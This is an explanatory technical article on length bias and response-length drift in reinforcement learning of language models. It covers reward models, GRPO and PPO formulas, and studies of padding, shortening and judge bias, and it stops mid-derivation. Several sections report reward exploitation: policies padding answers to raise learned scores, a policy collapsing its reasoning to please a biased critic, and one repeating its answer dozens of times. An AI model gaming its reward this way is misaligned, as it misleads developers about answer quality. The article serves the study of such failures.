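# Length bias and response-length drift in reinforcement learning of language models

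## How reinforcement learning changes the length of a model's answers

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The average length of the answers tends to change during this process. Over hundreds or thousands of training steps, it may double, shrink to almost nothing, or grow and then fall back. Length drift is any such change in the average. Length bias is a tendency of the reward or the training algorithm's formulas to favor longer or shorter answers more than their quality justifies.

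Researchers first noticed answers getting longer when they trained models on human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that its models had come to write longer summaries. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) listed five later papers with the same observation, then measured the change and found that the average answer on one question-answering dataset went from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. Interest revived when *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning kept getting longer as its accuracy in mathematics rose.

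### Tokens, the policy and the end token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability as the next token. A sampling program draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next moves is called a policy, and here the policy is the language model being trained.

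*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model generating an answer until it either produces the end token, the vocabulary entry that stops the answer, or reaches the token cap. The cap is the largest number of tokens an answer may have in training, and the program cuts off any answer that reaches it.

At no point, then, does the procedure pick a length. Length is what comes out of a long series of small chances to stop. Write e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on for the probability of the end token at each position, given that the answer has not stopped before. The probability that an answer is exactly n tokens long, counting the end token, is

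P(length = n) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ₋₁) · eₙ

The probabilities of all tokens at a given position add up to one, so the end token can become more likely only if other tokens become less likely. In the middle of a word or an equation, the end token has almost no chance of being chosen. It becomes a real alternative at a few places, typically after something that could pass for a final answer, where the policy might stop or go on to check its work. Suppose a policy reaches such a place every 50 tokens and stops there half the time, so that its answers average 100 tokens. If the chance of stopping falls to a quarter, the average doubles to 200, even if nothing changes at any other position.

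Training can change the probability of the end token without acting on that token directly. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rewarding the correct part of a flawed solution, explains in an appendix that raising the end token's probability shortens answers. Raising another token's probability at a point where the answer could plausibly have ended lowers the end token's probability and so lengthens answers.

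### Where the reward comes from

For tasks such as summarising or giving advice, no program can compute whether an answer is good. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the labels. The usual recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

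P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)) over all the pairs. Only differences between scores carry meaning, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions as they were. Length appears nowhere in the formula. But the network is free to use any feature of the text that helps it predict the labels, and the number of tokens is one such feature.

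When a program can check a model's answers, developers can use a verification function instead of a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The verifier commonly returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the verifier compared final answers to mathematics problems, written in a prescribed format, with the known results, and ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight covered the layout of the response. DeepSeek-AI deliberately avoided neural reward models in this training because it had seen them exploited in large runs. A verifier of this kind gives a correct answer the same reward of 1 whether it is 200 or 20,000 tokens long.

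### One training step

A step begins with sampling. The current policy writes one or more answers to each of a batch of prompts (in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's case, 16 answers to each of 32 questions) and the reward model or verifier scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage, A. The last part of the step changes the network's parameters, for every token of every answer, in proportion to

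A · ∇ log π(token | prompt and answer so far)

Here π is the policy, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more probable at this position. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Lambert explains that a baseline makes individual updates much less noisy, and leaves their average direction unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled tokens.

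Algorithms differ mainly in how they find the baseline and how they restrain the update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice in the early work on human preferences, trains an additional network, the value model, to predict from each point in an answer the reward still to come, so that each token gets an advantage of its own. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises

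min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage gets no further push once it reaches 0.12.

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive, and it is hard to train well when the reward arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed it. The resulting algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their own average as the baseline. An answer with reward R has the advantage

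A = (R − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. In its basic form it gives this one number to every token of the answer, so a mistaken line in a solution that ends well goes up with the rest, and so does the end token.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) shows how much answer length can depend on the end token's reward. In an early version of the method, almost every token earned a reward of zero or more, and the end token received no special reward. Answers grew uncontrollably long. Computing a single reward for the entire answer and assigning it to the end token alone fixed the problem.

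### A group of four answers

For example, a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, each capped at 1,000 tokens. A verifier gives the one right answer a reward of 1 and the three wrong answers a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

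| Answer | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | +1.73 | Raises 199 ordinary tokens and the end token |
| B | 350 | 0 | −0.58 | Lowers 349 ordinary tokens and the end token |
| C | 500 | 0 | −0.58 | Lowers 499 ordinary tokens and the end token |
| D | 1,000, cut off at the cap | 0 | −0.58 | Lowers 1,000 ordinary tokens; there is no end token |

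The advantages add up to zero, but their effects on length do not cancel exactly. Answer A makes stopping at token 200 more likely. B and C make stopping less likely at the points where they stopped, but they also make the policy less likely to write the hundreds of tokens that took it past earlier chances to stop. D never stopped, so it only makes continuing less likely. The net effect on length depends on the lengths in the group and on the weight that the loss (the quantity the algorithm minimises) gives to each answer.

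If all four answers had been wrong, or all four right, every reward would have equaled the mean and the group would have provided no learning signal. A reward model rarely gives every answer the same score. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding ten to all four scores would not change these advantages, which suits a reward model whose scores are meaningful only as differences. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same advantages. If four answers are equally good and the reward model slightly favors the longest, GRPO turns that bias into an update of normal size.

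### Staying near the starting point

Most training on human preferences includes a brake. Stiennon and colleagues maximised not the raw score but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the brake. Averaged over sampled answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores deserve some trust. GRPO puts the same penalty into the loss and leaves the reward alone. In either form the penalty covers the end token along with all the others, and so it resists changes in length without mentioning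 length.

The second reason no longer holds with a verifier, because a program that checks the final answer does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty for this reason, and Lambert notes that many reasoning projects have turned it off entirely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept a weak penalty, with β = 0.001, but its developers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. A penalty like that slows drift from one stretch of training to the next but does not keep the policy's answers near their original length.

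### Drift, bias and exploitation

When the length of a model's answers changes, people often suspect that the model has found a way to score well without answering well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this failure, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. What counts as poor remains a choice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. This definition is too strict for many questions about length. It excludes a model that earns more reward by padding its answers if readers find them neither better nor worse than before. Reward exploitation in the broader sense includes this case,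 because it means raising the reward without raising the quality that the reward stands for.

Counting tokens is enough to establish length drift. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports considerable drift in training with language models as graders. On legal and financial questions, the mean response grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. In another run, the mean fell from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps, and the collapsed policy scored below its untrained baseline. The growth is harder to judge, and the paper notes that it includes no dedicated test for reward hacking.

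These phenomena can also occur separately in other ways. A reward model can have a length bias that doesn't affect the policy's answers because a strong KL penalty keeps their length about the same. A policy can exploit its reward through flattery without changing the length of its answers. Length drift can also accompany a large gain in quality, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer and its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

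### Where pressure on length can come from

The most obvious source of a change in length is the reward. A learned score may correlate with length because the preference labels did, and even a verifier can favour longer or shorter answers if correct ones happen to differ in length from incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank toward zero length under plain GRPO, but grew until training became unstable under the paper's own reward without its length penalty.

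The loss formula can also cause length drift, even when neither the reward model nor the verifier has a length bias. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defined it, divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, so a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one.

Finally, the change in length depends on the problems in the training set, how long the model's answers were at the start, and the cap on response length. An answer cut off by the cap usually receives no reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. DeepSeek-AI raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that step.

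## Why learned rewards correlate with length, and how training follows them

Length helps a reward model predict preference labels whenever the longer answer won more often than the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues measured this effect on three early public preference datasets. WebGPT contains answers to open-ended questions, labeled by human annotators. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and upvotes determine which of two answers is labeled better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers. The answer written under a prompt asking for unhelpful output is labeled worse, without anyone judging the text.

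Always picking the longer answer matches the preference label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Random choice would match 50% of the time, so the labels favor length only slightly. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight answers to each prompt and compared scores with lengths, the average correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT's reward model had the strongest correlation even though its labels favor length the least.

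### From a slight lean to a strong correlation

Part of the explanation is that the agreement rate measures how often the longer answer wins, while the correlation measures how closely scores and lengths move together, regardless of the size of the score differences. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would fit WebGPT best, under the Bradley-Terry formula, by scoring the longer answer d points higher, where σ(d) = 0.557, the share of comparisons the longer answer wins. That makes d = ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. This difference is small, but only length affects the scores, so the correlation is as high as it would be if the longer answer had won 99% of the comparisons.

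A real reward model's scores correlate less with length if it has also learned to detect other things, such as errors and irrelevant passages, because its scores then vary for reasons unrelated to length. A high correlation therefore partly reflects how little else the model has learned. The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of held-out labels correctly, only six points more than the longer-answer rule. The RLCD model does not fit this explanation perfectly, because its scores still correlated with length at 0.67 even though its accuracy was 80%, 17 points more than the rule.

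To find out what the reward models had learned, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes through the data and, from the second pass on, recorded a confidence value for every training pair, defined as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. A large positive value means that the model scored the preferred answer much higher, and a large negative value means that it scored the other answer much higher. Most pairs stayed near zero. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average confidence and computed how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one. This share rose very regularly with confidence. The preferred answer was usually longer when confidence was strongly positive and shorter when it was strongly negative, so in both cases the model usually gave the longer answer the higher score.

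The reward models therefore learned very little from most of the labels, perhaps because annotators disagreed or had reasons too subtle for models of that size. They learned mostly from a small number of easy pairs, in which length reliably predicted the preferred response. This is how a dataset where the longer response wins only 55.7% of the time can produce a reward model whose scores have a 0.72 correlation with length. It also explains why the share of longer winners in a dataset is a poor predictor of the bias. Even after the researchers balanced RLCD by length, the correlation there was 0.62.

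The same bias toward longer answers appears when a reward model's accuracy is split by whether the preferred answer was the longer one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured this on conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. Ordinary reward models built on the open language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B got about 81% of those pairs right. When the preferred answer was shorter, they got 57% and 48% right, the latter slightly below chance. This gap is not visible in their overall accuracies of 70% and 66%.

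Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the reward model's score from answer length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases declined gradually. A single correlation coefficient does not show this change in slope. A reward model whose length bias is strong among short answers might therefore do little to lengthen the output of a policy that already writes 500-token answers.

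Two years earlier, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had found a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 model answers on the same family of data. They describe length as a confounding factor. Annotators may prefer longer texts just for their length, but length also tends to accompany the content they care about. The label records only which answer won, not how much content and length each contributed, and length is much easier for the network to detect.

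### What PPO did with these rewards

The effect on training is easiest to calculate for GRPO. It computes advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the correlation between score and length determines how strongly training favors longer answers. If that correlation is 0.72 within a group, an answer one standard deviation longer than the group's average will have an advantage of about 0.72 on average, which turns the small 0.23-point lead into a strong incentive.

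Singhal and colleagues used PPO, which does not rescale rewards within a group, so they had to measure how much of the policy's reward gain came from length. They sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. Suppose a policy's 80-token answers score 0 and its 200-token answers score 0.8, before and after training. If training moves every answer from 80 tokens to 200, the average reward rises by 0.8, but answers of a given length score no better than before. The researchers averaged the gains within bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

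| Dataset | Mean length before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of gain unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. The 2% figure is fragile because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bins held examples from both before and after training. The researchers therefore repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average length to 120 tokens. The share rose to 15%, but the total reward gain was only 0.20. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

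The measure counts every reward gain that comes with extra tokens as a gain from length, even when those tokens add useful information. A share of 2% shows that the reward model's scores hardly improved for answers of a given length, but it doesn't show whether the longer answers were worth reading.

Length drift also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In the same study, DPO lengthened answers from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

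### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues went on to replace the reward model with a formula that ignores the text:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of the answer and L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1 regardless of its content, an answer half that long earns 0.5, and one twice as long earns 0.

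They compared each resulting policy with the model before reinforcement learning, using 500 prompts that the models had not trained on. The judges came from AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators by prompting OpenAI models in various ways to choose between two answers. The table gives each policy's win rate, with the mean length of its answers in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
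|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training: the longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The first two rows show the well-known result that a reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The WebGPT column suggests that the judges were not simply favoring longer answers. There, the length-only policy wrote answers half as long as those of standard PPO and won almost as often. It also did better than the longest of eight untrained samples, which were longer than its answers but won only 48% of the time.

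So training on length alone changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetition and rambling would take the policy far from its starting point, where the penalty is high, so being more descriptive was the way to write more with the least penalty. The third row supports this on WebGPT and RLCD, where the policy trained without the penalty wrote longer answers and won less often. On Stack, the penalty made almost no difference.

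The experiment shows that training with a reward that ignores content can produce a 56% win rate over the original model. A developer can therefore no longer cite a 58% win rate as evidence that the reward model captured what people value. The improvement may still be real, because a more descriptive answer may be a better one.

These results have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The policies were 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. Larger reward models might have learned more from the same labels, although a 13-billion-parameter version was only slightly more accurate. The simulated judges may favour length too, which would somewhat inflate the win rates in every row with longer answers. One reward model in the paper's appendix, described below, did not fit the pattern at all.

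### How much of the preference is deserved

People often want detail, and they tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one. Sometimes they explicitly ask for a long answer. Zhao and colleagues, whose method is designed to remove length from the reward, acknowledge that the true correlation between human preference and length may well not be zero. A reward model that excluded every feature associated with length would also exclude thoroughness.

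Two WebGPT examples from Singhal and colleagues show why it is hard to tell from length alone whether an answer has improved. One prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and added several sentences about glass, salt and sand. The longer answer is clearly better, although its explanation of why the nails separate is wrong. Another prompt asks why adults do not roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it gave seven, which also covered safety concerns and medical conditions and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Most readers would prefer the single sentence. A length-correlated reward favours the longer answer in both cases.

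A raw correlation between reward and length mixes a preference for information with a preference for length itself. Separating the two requires varying an answer's length while holding its quality fixed, or at least comparing equally correct answers, as the more informative recent studies do.

### Reward models in 2026

The figures above are out of date, because they describe reward models from 2023 and small experimental ones trained on older data, and developers have since filtered preference data with length in mind. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of the public rankings: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small network.

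The test used grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, the researchers prepared a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one of about the same length. They then had a language model make the correct solution wordier, averaging 477 words, without changing the answer. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether it sees the original or the wordier version.

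| Reward model | Correct, concise solution wins | Correct, wordy solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward long answers in almost pure form. It could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of the same length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was nearly three times as long. The four recent models have the opposite bias. Padding a correct solution lowered the rate at which they preferred it to a shorter, wrong one by 7 to 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers. Some of the drop may be justified if the model that padded the solutions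 introduced mistakes, but such mistakes can't easily explain a 25-point drop when another reward model dropped only 7 points on the same texts.

The same paper reports correlations between reward and length. When answers to all prompts in the RewardBench2 benchmark were pooled, the correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four recent models. These pooled figures reflect differences between prompts as well as any length bias, because some prompts call for longer answers and some are easier to answer well. Reinforcement learning compares each answer with a baseline for its own prompt, so the correlation among answers to a single prompt is the one relevant to training.

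Fein and colleagues also computed the correlation between reward and length within each prompt, using 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. For the four recent reward models, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.13 on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and from −0.02 to +0.03 on GSM8K. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which had the highest pooled correlation of the four (0.47), had within-prompt correlations of 0.09 on AlpacaEval and −0.02 on GSM8K. DeBERTa remained the most biased, at 0.17 and 0.30.

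These values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found with a similar calculation. How much of the difference reflects better reward models is uncertain, because the prompts and the model writing the answers had also changed, and even the old DeBERTa model scored well under 0.55 on the new test. A correlation near zero is consistent with the heavy penalty for padded solutions, because ordinary samples from one model differ moderately in length and the padded solutions lie far outside that range. A reward can be nearly flat across the lengths the policy now produces and fall steeply at much greater lengths. If so, training would affect length very little at first and strongly discourage longer responses later, but Fein and colleagues did not test this by training policies on these reward models.

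### Language models as judges

Many developers now get labels or rewards by prompting a general-purpose language model to compare or grade answers. Measurements of length bias are less consistent for these judges than for reward models.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest effect. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges, among them GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge reached a decision, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. This reduced the average gap to about one word, and the longer summary's win rate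 fell to 57%.

This shows that length, or something that goes with it, drove many of the verdicts, but not that those verdicts were wrong. A summary with 14 more words can mention another finding, and the study collected no human judgments to check whether readers agreed. The remaining 57% also needs careful interpretation, because one extra word can hardly make a summary better or even look longer. The judges were probably responding to some other trait of the slightly longer summaries, such as the style of the model that wrote them.

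*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) comes closer to holding quality fixed. It uses 50 pairs written so that one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict is a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be noise, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be noise.

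Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reward content but not padding, as one would want. The other three judges rewarded both. Markdown formatting was a stronger superficial influence than length. Four of the five judges favoured formatted text over the same content in plain prose, by margins of 0.40 to 0.76. If developers reduce the reward for length, optimization may shift to another superficial feature, a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) addresses.

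At the other extreme, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. The highest value, 0.010, belonged to GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the four judges in the Guardian experiment. The same model can evidently look nearly neutral in one study and strongly biased toward length in another. The paper warns against generalising from its single rubric and its one way of measuring the effect of length. A judge's published bias score is a poor guide to how it will behave with a different prompt on different material, so developers need to test the judge on answers like those it will grade.

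### When the learned score favours short answers

The harmlessness reward model in the appendix of Singhal and colleagues was an exception. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this reward did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and rarely do harm, so brevity is an easy clue to harmlessness in such data. Learning from labels does not inherently favour long answers, because the network uses length in whichever direction helps it predict the labels.

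The most detailed study of a bias toward short answers, *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026), involves no human preferences. Li and colleagues first used ordinary PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems, with a verifier supplying the reward. Because the only reward was a 1 or a 0 at the end, PPO's value model, or critic, learned to estimate from the text so far the probability that the answer would be correct. Developers normally discard the critic after training. Li and colleagues froze it and continued training the policy with the critic's estimate at the last token as the only reward and no KL penalty.

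Given a correct and an incorrect answer from the pool, the critic scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time. It also scored long answers lower, and most of that difference was justified because long answers were less often correct. Among 16,384 sampled answers, accuracy fell from 92% in the shortest tenth to 14% among those that hit the token cap, and the critic's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.13.

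The critic's score declined with length even among answers that were all correct or all incorrect. It dropped from 0.92 for the shortest correct answers to 0.61 for the longest under the cap, and from 0.37 to 0.17 for incorrect ones. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length correlated at −0.43. Long answers had usually been wrong in the critic's training data, and the critic had learned to score answers lower for being long.

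In an early run with the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The average score started 0.19 above the true share of correct answers, and the gap grew to 0.70. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 17 points at step 100 and 32 points by step 230, and the model had almost stopped reasoning. That run used an older critic and a higher cap, but the final critic produced the same kind of failure, shortening answers by 35% in 87 steps.

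### Four strengths of correction

The natural fix is to subtract the length bias from the score. Removing the overall trend with length would overcorrect, because long answers were in fact wrong more often. Li and colleagues therefore divided sampled answers into ten length bands and looked at correct and incorrect answers separately. If correct answers in a band score 0.10 above the average correct answer, and incorrect answers there score 0.06 above the average incorrect one, the correction for that band is the mean of the two, 0.08. Subtracting it removes most of the advantage due to length and keeps the gap between correct and incorrect answers in that band unchanged.

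They then trained four policies on the continuous score, each with a different amount of correction. One had no correction, two used the correction curve up to a certain length and a constant value beyond it, and one used the whole curve. To put the four on one scale, they divided the variation in the correction within a group of eight answers by the average difference in score between correct and incorrect answers. The table gives accuracies on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

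| Correction applied | Strength | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Curve up to 2,828 tokens | 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Curve up to 3,558 tokens | 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Whole curve | 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without correction the answers shrank, and with the full correction curve they grew by a third. Each setting had a single run and the runs differed in duration, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction is consistent. One could look for the correction strength at which the drift vanishes, which is near 20% on these figures, but the balance would be delicate because the correction describes the initial policy's answers and training changes the policy.

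The fully corrected run peaked at 29.2% on AIME, the best result in the paper and above the 25.0% of PPO with a real verifier. This suggests that the critic's score contains useful information that a plain right-or-wrong reward lacks. The gain then disappeared. By the end, 97% of the training answers reached the length cap, and the policy repeated its final result an average of 68 times per answer, compared with fewer than two at the start. Exact repetition of text remained rare and the randomness of the policy's choices hardly changed, so the usual warning signs of a broken run were missing.

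Li and colleagues also tried this reward with advantages calculated relative to the group, as in GRPO. Accuracy sooner peaked and answers sooner reached the length cap. Subtracting the group's mean does not cancel a correction that differs from answer to answer, and dividing by the group's standard deviation made the correction a larger part of the advantage.

### Why a yes-or-no reward stopped the drift

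What held length steady was a change in the form of the reward. Li and colleagues kept the correction and added a threshold:

R = 1 if v − b(length) > 0.5215, and 0 otherwise

where v is the critic's score at the last token and b is the correction for the answer's length. They chose the cutoff on 512 answers that the verifier had already marked, so that the share of answers earning a 1 matched the share that were correct. On those answers the rule agreed with the verifier 93.4% of the time.

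If a correct answer has a corrected score of 0.80 and a shorter version would score 0.85, a continuous reward adds 0.05 for the cut and increases with each further cut that raises the score. With the threshold, both versions earn 1, so the policy gains nothing from the cut. A poor answer that moves from 0.10 to 0.20 also gains nothing, because it stays below the cutoff. Length can now affect the reward only for answers so close to the cutoff that a small change in score moves them across it, and most answers are not that close.

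The threshold does not work well without the length correction. In another run, Li and colleagues applied a cutoff of 0.6 to the uncorrected score. Answers shortened by 20% in 100 steps, and accuracy fell by four points. This is probably because the critic gave the longest correct answers under the cap an average raw score of 0.61. Many of them must have fallen below the cutoff and received no reward, while short correct answers scored well above it. The correction moves equally good long and short answers to similar distances from the cutoff. Some dependence on length remained after the correction. Scores fell with length among correct answers and rose with length among incorrect ones. The threshold limits how much reward the policy can gain from this remaining dependence.

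With both parts in place, length stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of 310 to 378 steps. The correction in these runs had a strength of 91% on the table's scale, more than in any of the continuous runs, yet the answers did not grow. Accuracy averaged 41.1% over four tests, about level with the 41.8% for PPO with a verifier. However, these runs did not reach the higher peak that the continuous score had reached.

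With the yes-or-no reward, the policy still found wrong answers that the critic accepted. By step 300, the critic was approving about five percentage points more answers than the verifier would have, up from one point or less at the start. The experiments also cover only one modestly sized model and only mathematics.

The method would be harder to apply to a reward model trained on preferences. The critic's score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and a verifier could be used to set the cutoff. A preference score has no fixed zero, and there is no verifier for determining how many answers should pass.

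## How a right-or-wrong reward moves length without mentioning it

A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't have the length bias of a learned score, but training with it still changes response length. If a model's correct answers to a problem are shorter than its incorrect ones, making correct answers more likely also makes short answers more likely.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Its correct answers average 600 tokens and its incorrect ones 900, so the overall mean is 750. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60% and the average length of each kind stays the same, the mean falls to 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 900 = 720.

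### Adding up the push on every token

Han and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for GRPO in an appendix. An answer of ℓ tokens that ended by itself contains ℓ − 1 ordinary tokens and one end token, all with the same advantage A. They count each ordinary token as a push of A toward longer answers and the end token as a push of A toward shorter ones. The answer's net push is then

(ℓ − 1)A − A = ℓA − 2A

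The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the −2A terms cancel when we sum over the group. The group's net push is therefore the sum of A × ℓ over its answers.

With a reward of 1 or 0, let μ be the share of correct answers among the N in the group. The standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Each correct answer has the advantage (1 − μ)/σ and each incorrect one −μ/σ. Write L₁ for the mean length of the Nμ correct answers and L₀ for that of the N(1 − μ) incorrect ones. Then

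net push = Nμ · (1 − μ)/σ · L₁ − N(1 − μ) · μ/σ · L₀ = N · μ(1 − μ)/σ · (L₁ − L₀)

and since μ(1 − μ) = σ²,

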